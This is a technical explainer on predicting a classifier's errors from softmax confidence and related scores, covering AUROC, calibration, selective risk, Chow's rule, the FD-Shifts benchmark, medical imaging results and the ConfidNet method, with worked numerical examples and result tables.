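# Softmax and detector confidence as predictors of a network's errors, compared with predictors that see only the input

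## What error prediction is and how it is measured

Error prediction is the task of judging, without the true label, whether a trained neural network's answer to a given input is wrong. Papers also call it failure prediction or misclassification detection. It is useful when a system has an alternative to acting on a doubtful answer. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière et al., 2019) mentions handing the case to a person, switching to a back-up system with other sensors, or triggering an alarm. Any such alternative is a fallback, and the network whose errors are being predicted is the base network.

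Most base networks output a number with each answer that people read as confidence. That number is available only after a full run, meaning one complete pass of the input through the network. An input-only predictor is a separate model that estimates the chance of error from the raw image or text without running the base network, so its estimate can come sooner and may take less computation. Comparing the two requires some idea of how the confidence number is produced and a measure of how well each score predicts errors.

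### From raw class scores to a confidence

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax output for class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

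Suppose a classifier chooses between cat, dog and fox, and its logits for an image are 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, and their sum is 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for fox, so the classifier answers "cat". The largest output, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the usual measure of a classifier's confidence.

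Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the exponential grows fast, raising the logit for cat from 3 to 5 raises the MSP from 0.84 to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many high-confidence mistakes to this growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. An MSP of 0.84 therefore can't be read as an 84% chance of being right without further evidence. The MSP may still predict errors well, because it only has to be lower for errors than for correct answers. Object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find, attach a different kind of score to each box.

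### What counts as an error

Error prediction is a yes-or-no task whose label is 1 if the base network's answer to an input is wrong and 0 if it is right. The label therefore depends on both the network and the input. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a network's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and point out that a network with a different architecture or different weights will probably have a different scope. For example, one classifier can misclassify a blurred photograph of a ship that another classifies easily. Retraining the base network also changes the labels, so a predictor fitted to the old network's errors may no longer fit the new one.

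### Three places to read a warning

A warning can come from the raw input before the network runs, from its internal layers while it runs, or from its output afterwards. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort existing detectors this way in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Some input detectors look for unusual statistical patterns. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of trouble. Detectors that use the internal layers examine the base network's intermediate features, such as their distance from the features of the training images. The classic output-based warning is a threshold on the MSP.

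According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, similarly treats the input, the output and the "situation representation" inside the network as separate targets for monitoring. The paper argues that the internal target still lacks a proper monitor. An image can look valid at the pixel level and produce a confident output while the features the network normally relies on are absent from its internal layers.

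How early a predictor can read a network's internal activations depends on the layer it uses. The confidence network of Corbière and colleagues reads the layer just before the classifier's output, when the base network has done nearly all its computation. An input-only predictor can run before the base network starts, but it has no information about how that network processes the current input, so it has to rely on what it learned from earlier successes and failures. The amount of computation it can save depends on how much a full run of the base network requires.

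### Ranking answers: AUROC

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen error, with a tie counting as half. For example, a base network might give three correct answers, with confidence 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two errors, with confidence 0.70 and 0.50. Pairing each correct answer with each error gives six pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.60 against 0.70, so the AUROC is five out of six, or 83%. A score that is the same for every answer gets 50%. At that value, according to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a score "carries no information about correctness".

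The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct answers flagged, as the threshold below which answers are flagged varies. A threshold of 0.55 flags one of the two errors and no correct answers. A threshold of 0.65 also flags one of the three correct answers, and a threshold of 0.80 flags both errors and that same correct answer. The area under these steps is 1/3 × 1/2 plus 2/3 × 1, which is again 5/6.

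Ties occur in practice and can distort a comparison. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so softmax outputs very close to 1 are rounded to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured this effect for a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The AUROC of the MSP was 85.9% in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 94.9% in 64-bit arithmetic. A new predictor may therefore outperform a 32-bit softmax score only because of rounding.

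### Ranking is not calibration

Squaring all five scores gives 0.90, 0.81 and 0.36 for the correct answers and 0.49 and 0.25 for the errors. The order is the same as before, so the AUROC is too, and the errors are no easier to tell from the correct answers. But squaring does change calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. The original scores average 0.73, which overstates the actual share of 60% by 13 points, while the squared scores average 0.56, which understates it by about 4.

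Scores can also be well calibrated but rank answers poorly. A score of 0.60 for all five answers would match the share of correct answers exactly, but would be useless for picking out the errors. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that ranking and calibration are independent requirements, and that a system that only applies a cut-off needs only the ranking. Its designers can choose the cut-off on labelled validation data, for example to reject 20% of cases. Calibration matters when a doctor reads the score as a probability, or when a system has to compare the expected loss from an error with the loss from using the fallback. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk control in image classification, uses 15 bins and reports the result separately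 from the ranking measures.

Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, divides all logits by the same number before the softmax. Corbière and colleagues write that this does not change the ranking of the confidence scores, but that is guaranteed only for two classes. For example, with three classes, an input with logits 2, 0 and 0 has an MSP of 0.79, and one with logits 1.2, 0 and −10 has an MSP of 0.77. Halving all the logits changes the MSPs to 0.58 and 0.64, which reverses their order.

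### Coverage and selective risk

A system with a fallback does not have to accept every answer. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Accepting the five answers one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, gives these values for coverage and selective risk:

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
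| 0.95 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

Selective risk can fall as coverage rises. Here it falls between 60% and 80% coverage because the next answer accepted is correct. A designer who can tolerate no errors in this sample has to send three of the five cases to the fallback.

Researchers often summarize such a table with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *ShiftGuard* computes it as the plain average of the selective risks, which is 0.197 for the five answers. A perfect ranking of the same answers would still give 0.13, because two of the five are wrong. AURC therefore depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the base network.

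Researchers disagree about whether a measure of error prediction should also reflect the classifier's accuracy. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) prefers AUROC because an ensemble of networks can have a lower risk-coverage curve than a single network merely by making fewer mistakes, even if both are equally good at spotting them. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, the area under that curve, because some confidence methods interfere with the classifier's training. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to spot, which raises AUROC even as the system as a whole deteriorates. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different comparisons. When the base network stays fixed and only the predictor changes, as in a fair test of confidence against an input-only predictor, all candidates face the same errors, so AUROC does not have this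 problem.

AURC also gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. An error at the top of the list counts in every row of the table, and it raises the selective risk most in the rows where few answers have been accepted. With five answers, it adds more than eleven times as much to the AURC as an error at the bottom. Traub and colleagues divide the accepted errors by all inputs instead of by the accepted ones, which reduces the ratio to five. In their benchmark, this changed the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. Neither version accounts for how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage and still differ in the total harm from their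 mistakes.

### Why rare errors make alarms imprecise

If a base network makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, a threshold that flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers raises 135 alarms, 40 for errors and 95 for correct answers. Its recall, the share of errors it flags, is 80%, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are for errors, is about 30%. If the network were wrong on half of the 1,000 answers, a threshold with the same two rates would flag 400 errors and 50 correct answers, for a precision of about 89%. Precision changes with the network's error rate even though the predictor's two rates, and therefore its point on the ROC curve, are the same in both cases.

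Precision may matter more than AUROC to a hospital or factory that pays a person to look into every alarm. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over all thresholds, and the area under it (AUPR) summarizes it in one number. For a random score, the AUPR roughly equals the share of errors, 5% in the first example, so a value is hard to interpret without that share. The AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive. On handwritten digits, where only 1.7% of answers were wrong, Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 97% from the MSP. The AUPR was 100% with correct answers as the positive class, but only 48% with errors as the positive class.

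Corbière and colleagues use the version with errors as the positive class as their main measure. It suits their purpose but is poorly suited to comparing results across base networks. Jaeger and colleagues observe that it is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes.

### Wrong is not the same as unfamiliar

Much of the research on warnings for neural networks concerns a related task, out-of-distribution detection, which means detecting inputs that differ from those the network was trained on. Such a difference between training and use is called distribution shift. Networks tend to do worse under shift, so an input's unfamiliarity is a plausible proxy for error. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error prediction and out-of-distribution detection as separate problems, although they used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) for both.

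A network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Guérin and colleagues tested a standard network on the CIFAR-10 test images and on the same images at three levels of added brightness. It was right on 93.7% of the original images and on 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% of the brightened ones. A monitor that rejected every image at the first brightness level as unfamiliar, and accepted the originals, would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped. It would also miss the network's errors on the original images, which make up 6.3% of them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that the network usually gets some of its training examples wrong too, although by the usual definition no input is more familiar than those. Unfamiliarity guarantees an error only when the true class is missing from the network's list, as when a classifier of cats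 and dogs is shown an airplane.

Confidence does not reliably measure unfamiliarity either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish uncertainty about which label fits from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. An ambiguous picture of a familiar kind produces low confidence, while an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier may produce high confidence if it happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs.

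The choice of label can reverse a comparison between two scores. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients. It measured the share of unwanted inputs each score accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the wanted ones. The MSP did 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all familiar images counted as wanted, including those the network misclassified, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones counted. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs an artificial case in which the best detector of unfamiliar inputs is the worst detector of misclassifications. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by using two scores, each with its own threshold.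 The first is used to decide whether the input is familiar and, if it is, the second is used to decide whether to trust the network's answer.

An input-only predictor fitted only to the training images learns which inputs are familiar, and its output would be the same for every base network trained on those images. To predict the errors of one particular network, it also needs a record of which inputs that network got right and wrong.

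## Why softmax confidence is informative, and how informative it is

Suppose a classifier's softmax outputs were the true probabilities of the classes given the input. If they were 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog on some photograph, then 70% of all photographs that look just like it would show cats. The classifier would answer "cat" and be wrong 30% of the time. For any input x, the chance of error would be exactly one minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

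$$P(\text{error} \mid x) = 1 - \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

### Chow's rule

Under that assumption, a system with a fallback should refuse the inputs with the lowest MSP. Suppose a policy accepts an input with a 40% chance of error and refuses one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors by 0.3 without changing coverage. Such a swap improves any policy that departs from the MSP order, so ranking by MSP gives the lowest expected selective risk at every coverage. The cut-off can also be calculated if the costs of errors and checks are known. If a wrong answer costs 100 euros and a reliable check by a person costs 5, the system should accept only answers with an MSP above 0.95.

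Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. *ShiftGuard* credits him with the first study of the trade-off between errors and rejections. A related result is that no score has a higher AUROC than the true probability of being correct, given the same information. Kalita and Singh (2026) use this result in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*

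Even this best possible score can have a modest AUROC. If half of 100 inputs have a true MSP of 0.9 and the other half have 0.6, the classifier gets 45 of the first group and 30 of the second right, leaving 5 and 20 errors. Comparing every correct answer with every error, and counting ties as half, gives an AUROC of only 70%. No score computed from the same input could predict which answers within each group will be wrong. A low AUROC therefore doesn't prove that the confidence score is poor, because the task may be ambiguous.

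### The premise that fails

Trained networks do not output the true class probabilities. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. With unlimited data, the average loss would be lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities. But training sets are finite, and a large network can fit nearly all of their labels. After that, pushing the logits further apart keeps reducing the training loss, but it also raises confidence on new inputs, including those the network gets wrong.

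The network in *ShiftGuard* is a typical example of overconfidence. Its training loss ended at 0.0068, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% on the correct label. On 1,000 images held out from training, its average maximum softmax probability (MSP) was 98.1%, but it classified only 92.4% of them correctly. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) likewise describes medical imaging models as often overconfident even when they are wrong.

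This kind of overconfidence makes the cost calculation wrong, because an MSP of 0.95 no longer means a 5% chance of error. Chow's rule can still rank inputs correctly, since ranking requires only that a higher MSP goes with a lower chance of error. That condition fails when the network is more overconfident on some kinds of input than on others. For example, a blurred image and a sharp one may have the same MSP but very different chances of being classified correctly.

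### Why unclear inputs tend to get low confidence

The softmax formula does not guarantee that confidence will be lower on unfamiliar inputs. In simple illustrations with two input dimensions, a network's confidence often keeps rising as a point moves away from the training data. Yet Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) detects unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 75% to 99% on common image benchmarks, and that methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. They attribute this moderate success to two effects of ordinary training.

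One concerns the geometry of the last layer. The logit for class i is the product of a weight vector w for that class and the vector z of final-layer activations, which can be written as

$$\text{logit}_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. In trained networks the weight vectors turn out to have similar lengths and to point in roughly evenly spaced directions, and the training images of each class cluster around their own vector. That leaves a large region between the clusters where no class clearly wins and confidence is low. To test whether the arrangement matters, Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three handwritten digits with the last-layer weights frozen in various positions. Accuracy was above 99% in every case. But when they used softmax confidence to tell digits from pictures of clothing, the AUROC was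 98.9% with evenly spaced weights and only 70% to 74% with three poorer arrangements.

The other effect is filtering. A deep network learns to extract the features that distinguish its training classes and to discard the rest. An image without those features produces weak activations or an unusual combination of them. Weak activations make the vector z short, which shrinks all the logits together and makes the softmax output more even, as a higher temperature would. An unusual combination produces a z that isn't close to any of the weight vectors. Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit classifier, and the patterns it classified with the highest confidence all somewhat resembled digits.

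Filtering can also produce high confidence by mistake. If the network discards the details that distinguish an unfamiliar object from a familiar one, no score computed from the last layer can separate them. In experiments with a standard image network on five data sets, softmax confidence reached an average AUROC of 88.4%. Pearce and colleagues attribute 7.4 of the missing 11.6 points to overlap between familiar and unfamiliar objects in the last layer, and 4.2 to regions where the softmax is too confident. Networks pretrained on a large general image collection reached 99.5%.

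All of these experiments concern unfamiliar data. The explanation extends to misclassified familiar images only by analogy. For example, a smudged 7 that shares features with a 1 should also fall between two clusters. Whether errors actually have lower confidence has to be tested.

### The first measurements

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the baseline in 2016 by measuring the MSP on images, text and speech. They used a small network with three fully connected layers for MNIST handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they used a wide residual network, a much deeper image model. Their text classifiers were simple: the one that labels IMDB film reviews as positive or negative averages each review's word vectors and applies a linear classifier. They also tested networks that label each word with its part of speech.

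| Task | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR for errors | Mean MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.7% | 97% | 48% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 5.0% | 93% | 43% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 20.7% | 87% | 62% | 66% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 82% | 36% | 74% |
| Newsgroup topics (15) | 7.3% | 89% | 42% | 53% |
| Reuters news topics (40) | 7.6% | 91% | 45% | 62% |
| Parts of speech, newspaper text | 3.7% | 96% | 51% | 71% |
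| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 89% | 53% | 69% |

The MSP separated correct answers from errors far better than chance on every task. On MNIST, wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, yet the AUROC was 97% because correct answers had even higher confidence. For images, the AUROC fell as the classifier's error rate rose. This pattern did not hold across tasks, since the film-review classifier made fewer errors than the CIFAR-100 network but had a lower AUROC.

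Because errors are rare, a predictor with an AUROC above 90% can still raise many false alarms. On CIFAR-10 the AUPR for errors was 43%, so averaged over all levels of recall, more than half of the alarms would be false. Alarms raised at random would be right 5% of the time, so softmax confidence did almost nine times better than chance. For film reviews it did only three times better, with an AUPR of 36% against 12% for random alarms.

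In *ShiftGuard*, which also uses CIFAR-10, the network made 708 errors on 10,000 test images, and its MSP had an AUROC of 92%. Sending the 1,000 least confident answers to a person would catch 425 of the errors. The person would also check 575 correct answers, and 283 errors would go through unchecked. A hospital might accept that workload, but 575 false alarms would probably be too many for an automatic system that stops a machine at each alarm.

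### The FD-Shifts benchmark

After 2016, researchers proposed many scores that they reported to be better than the MSP, usually each on its own data and with its own measure. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues tested a selection of them on a common benchmark, FD-Shifts, which covers six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), wild animals photographed by automatic cameras (iWildCam), tissue slides from several hospitals (CAMELYON) and everyday objects grouped into broad categories (BREEDS).

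The benchmark measures each score on familiar test images and under several kinds of distribution shift. In a sub-class shift, the classes stay the same but their members change, for example when slides come from a new hospital or when an ape classifier is shown a breed absent from its training data. Corruption shifts add 15 kinds of damage, such as noise or blur, at five strengths. In a new-class shift, the true class is not one the network can predict. The new class may be related to the old ones or come from a different context, such as a house number shown to an animal classifier.

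The competing scores included entropy, the largest raw logit, three methods that learn a confidence score during or after training, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Jaeger and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. They applied the scores to convolutional networks and, for a smaller selection, to vision transformers. Their main measure was the AURC, where lower is better.

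None of the rivals beat the softmax baseline across the whole range. The baseline was best or close to best on all familiar test sets and under every shift except new classes. The rivals' results were uneven, as the following AURC values for the convolutional networks show. ConfidNet is the confidence network of Corbière and colleagues, and DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain.

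| Test images | MSP | MSP averaged over dropout | Largest logit | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar | 0.062 | 0.053 | 0.090 | 0.143 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.289 | 0.269 | 0.312 | 0.290 | 0.311 |
| CAMELYON, familiar | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.143 | 0.132 | 0.218 |
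| CIFAR-100 network shown new classes | 0.321 | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.291 |

The "softmax baseline" in the headline result covers the first two columns. With convolutional networks, the dropout version had the lower AURC on all six familiar test sets, partly because averaging makes the classifier more accurate. But it needs 50 runs per image, and it did much worse with the vision transformer on slides from a new hospital, where its AURC was 0.304, against 0.063 for the plain MSP. A designer who wants a score from a single run avoids that failure but can't expect the baseline's full benefit.

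DeepGamblers and ConfidNet both beat the plain MSP on familiar tissue slides, but DeepGamblers lost its advantage on slides from the new hospital, and ConfidNet did much worse than the MSP on images of wild animals. The largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance usually did best on new classes from a different context, but did worse than the softmax scores on most of the milder shifts. Since a system in use usually faces more than one kind of failure, the plain MSP is a reasonable default unless unknown classes are the main worry.

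The best available score can still predict errors poorly. On tissue slides, the AURC of the plain MSP rose from 0.010 at the familiar hospitals to 0.143 at the new one, though part of that rise came from the classifier making more errors rather than from a worse ranking.

### Results from 2026

The AUROC of the MSP on familiar images has barely changed since 2016. On CIFAR-10 it was 93% for Hendrycks and Gimpel, 93.7% for the convolutional network of Jaeger and colleagues, and 92.3% in *ShiftGuard*, published in November 2026. The three networks differ in design and accuracy, so the agreement is unlikely to come from one training recipe.

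*ShiftGuard* tests whether adding a second signal to softmax confidence improves error prediction. Its classifier, a ResNet-18 convolutional network, labels 92.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and has an expected calibration error of 4.9%. The second signal is the distance between the network's internal features for an image and the average features of correctly classified images in the predicted class. Misclassified images tended to lie further from this average, and distance alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 82.2%. But combining distance with the MSP and entropy in a logistic regression fitted to 1,000 labelled images reduced the AUROC from about 92% to 88.1%.

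The damage was greatest among the answers ranked most trustworthy. The half of the test set with the lowest entropy contained 8 errors, while the half that the three-signal formula ranked highest contained 34. One explanation that *ShiftGuard* suggests but does not test is that most correct answers have an MSP very close to 1, where tiny differences still carry information about errors, and the noisier distance signal scrambles their order.

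A poorer ranking also makes it harder to guarantee a low error rate. *ShiftGuard* chose thresholds that keep the error rate of accepted answers below 5% with 95% statistical confidence. With 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, the system could accept 84.8% of the test images using entropy and 80.6% using the three-signal formula. With 250 labelled images, it could still accept 70.8% using entropy, but no threshold on the three-signal formula met the requirement. These results come from one training run on one data set, with a crude distance. They show that adding an informative signal can make a good confidence score worse, but they are weak evidence about better distances or shifted data.

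Kalita and Singh provide a broader test, with 201 evaluations across convolutional networks, vision transformers and small ensembles. They found that a network's answer is more likely to be right if it stays the same when the image is changed slightly, such as by a two-degree rotation or mild blur, but the MSP already contains most of that information. For 16 combinations of convolutional network and data set, a score based on this consistency had an average AUROC of 81.9%, against 87.6% for the MSP, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Of the many scores they tried on unshifted images, one clearly beat the MSP. It averages the confidence over several slightly altered copies of the image, and it raised the AUROC from 92.0% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 networks.

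### Entropy and margin

The MSP uses only the largest softmax output. Two other common scores, entropy and the margin, use more of the network's output. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all classes, and is high when the probability is spread widely. The margin is the gap between the two largest logits. Both come from the same forward pass and take almost no extra computation.

With two classes, the three scores always rank inputs identically, because each depends only on the gap between the two logits. With more classes, dividing the softmax formula by its largest term gives

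$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_2} + e^{-m_3} + \dots + e^{-m_K}}$$

where m₂ is the margin and the other m's are the gaps between the top logit and the remaining ones. If the runner-up is well ahead of the third class, the later terms are tiny and the MSP is again almost a function of the margin alone.

Entropy tracks the MSP most closely when confidence is high. With ten classes and an MSP of 0.99, the remaining 1% can lie on one class or spread over nine, but the entropy stays between 0.056 and 0.078. With an MSP of 0.98, it is at least 0.098. Both scores therefore rank the first input as more trustworthy than the second. Since most test images have an MSP near 1, the two scores rarely rank images differently. In *ShiftGuard*, the rank correlation between the MSP and entropy rounded to 1.000, and their AUROCs differed by 0.03 points.

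The MSP, entropy and margin can rank two inputs differently only when confidence is low, there are many classes, or both. Suppose a five-class network gives one input probabilities of 0.50, 0.47, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and another 0.44, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14. The first input ranks as more confident by the MSP and entropy, but the second does by the margin, because the gap between its top two probabilities is larger. If the probabilities were accurate, the first answer would be wrong 50% of the time and the second 56%, so the MSP ranking would be correct. By Chow's rule, entropy and the margin can improve on the MSP only when the softmax outputs are inaccurate.

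In practice the differences are small, and which score does better varies between tests. Kalita and Singh tested convolutional networks and found that the MSP and the margin each reached 88.3% on CIFAR-10, while entropy reached 87.3%. On retinal scans entropy was slightly ahead of the MSP, at 78.2% against 77.8%. Jaeger and colleagues found no general advantage for entropy. With 100 classes, its AURC on familiar images was 0.077, worse than the MSP's 0.070. A wide spread of small probabilities can change the entropy more when there are that many classes. For unfamiliar data, Pearce and colleagues found entropy consistently as good or better, by at most two points on standard networks.

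Some scores computed from logits predict errors less well than the MSP. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the largest raw logit had an average AUROC of 80.4%, 7 points below the MSP. The largest logit reflects the absolute size of the logits, whereas the chance of error depends mostly on how far the top class's logit exceeds the others.

### Medical images and corrupted photographs

The figures are lower for medical images. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained on X-rays from one American hospital. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether one of 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, was present in an image. The images came from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Confidence was the distance between the logit for a finding and the threshold for reporting it.

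In the chest X-ray study, 47% to 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false, depending on the network and site. Confidence separated these false reports from correct ones with an AUROC of only 61% to 69%. For findings that the networks did not report, where an error is a missed disease, the AUROC was 70% to 84%. Confidence was still the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and site. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's reports lowered the share of false ones from 57% to 42%.

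The AUROC for reported findings was already 65% and 66% at the training hospital, and the convolutional network did slightly better in Hanoi, with 69%, so the move to a new hospital does not explain the weak result. A more likely reason is that this test excludes the easy cases. Most photographs in CIFAR-10 are easy to classify, and the network's high confidence on them raises the AUROC, whereas every reported finding has already passed a threshold. The training hospital's labels were also extracted automatically from radiologists' reports, so some apparent errors may be correct answers with wrong labels.

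The thresholds, however, worked poorly after the move. At Stanford the convolutional network still ranked X-rays by their likelihood of showing edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUROC above 82%, but at the old threshold it detected under 1% of the cases, down from 42%. A cut-off on confidence could fail in the same way, so a hospital that adopts such a system would be wise to check the cut-off on local labelled images.

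No alternative to softmax confidence has become dominant in medicine. Kalita and Singh report that Steinmetz and colleagues, in their large 2026 benchmark of medical images under shift, found no score that was best across settings.

The evidence that shift can damage the ranking itself is clearer for photographs. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. The average AUROC of the MSP was 83.5%, compared with 92.0% on clean images. Noise was the worst case, leaving the networks' average confidence 38 points above their accuracy and reducing the AUROC of the margin to 75.3%. A score based on whether the network's answer changed after a slight blur reached 87.8% on the same images, so the noisy photographs contained information about the errors that was missing from the softmax outputs.

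## Confident errors and attempts to improve on the softmax score

A cut-off on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) catches only errors whose confidence falls below it. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise to a digit classifier, the average MSP was 91%, higher than the 86% average for misclassified digits. A better score has to use information that the MSP does not contain.

### How an error gets high confidence

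The softmax function compares the ten digits only with one another. If the largest logit leads the other nine by the same gap m, the MSP is

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-m}}$$

If the largest logit in a ten-digit classifier exceeds nine equal logits by 1, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.23. A lead of 3 gives 0.69, and a lead of 4.5 gives 0.91. The network has no output for "not a digit", so a patch of noise that slightly resembles an 8, and resembles the other digits even less, can still give 8 the largest logit. A lead of 4.5 is enough to produce the confidence that Hendrycks and Gimpel observed.

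The MSP is also the largest output by construction, whether the answer is right or wrong. When a network labels a dog as a cat, the MSP is the probability of "cat", and the low probability of "dog" doesn't directly affect it. With two classes, the MSP can't fall below 50% even when the answer is wrong. Corbière and colleagues blame this property for the large overlap between the confidence of correct and incorrect answers in their experiments.

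The softmax score omits some of the information in a classifier's features. The classifier computes its logits from the features in its last hidden layer, and some changes to those features leave the logits unchanged. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, computes 1,000 logits from 2,048 features, so the features can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. No score computed from the logits can separate two images whose features differ only in those directions.

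Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, extend this argument to the MSP itself. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features. To a first approximation, a small change in these features affects the MSP only through its component along one direction, the gradient, and changes along the other 767 directions have no effect. Any smooth score that reduces 768 features to one number, including any replacement for the MSP, also has 767 such directions, so the count is a weaker criticism of the MSP than it sounds. Shin and Kim accept that only experiments can determine whether the unused directions contain information about errors.

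An attacker can produce confident errors deliberately. Kalita and Singh altered images by at most 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, choosing the changes that pushed the network hardest towards a wrong answer. When they used the MSP to tell clean images from attacked ones, the AUROC was 37%. With changes of up to 8/255, it was 2%. An AUROC below 50% means that the attacked images usually had higher confidence than the clean ones.

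### Learning the probability of the true class

The probability a network gives to the correct label would be a much better warning than the MSP. Corbière and colleagues call it the true class probability (TCP):

$$\text{TCP}(x, y^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid x)$$

Here y* is the true label. For a correct answer the TCP equals the MSP, while for an error it is lower. If the TCP is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the answer must be right. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must be above 1/K, so the answer must be wrong. Between these limits the answer can be right or wrong. For example, with ten classes and a TCP of 0.3, the answer is right if the other nine classes share the remaining 0.7 evenly, and wrong if one of them has 0.5.

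In practice few answers fall in the uncertain range, and the TCP separates errors almost perfectly. That is less impressive than it looks, since computing the TCP requires the true label. Corbière and colleagues therefore trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate it:

1. They train the classifier in the usual way and freeze it.
2. They attach five fully connected layers to the features just before the classifier's output. The last of them produces one number between 0 and 1.
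3. They train these layers on the classifier's own training images, for which the TCP is known, by minimizing the squared difference between the estimate and the TCP.
4. They copy the layers that extract the features and fine-tune the copy for estimating confidence. The original stays frozen, so the classifier's answers do not change.

Up to and including the third step, the only extra computation at run time comes from a small head on a network that has already run. After the fourth step, the system needs two feature extractors, which nearly doubles the computation per input. Fine-tuning raised the AUPR for errors by 2.0 points on digits and 1.0 point on CIFAR-100, so most of the benefit is available without it.

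| Task and network | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR for errors, MSP | AUPR for errors, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | 97.1% | 97.8% | 37.7% | 57.4% |
| MNIST digits, convolutional | 98.6% | 98.8% | 35.1% | 45.9% |
| SVHN house numbers | 93.2% | 93.4% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
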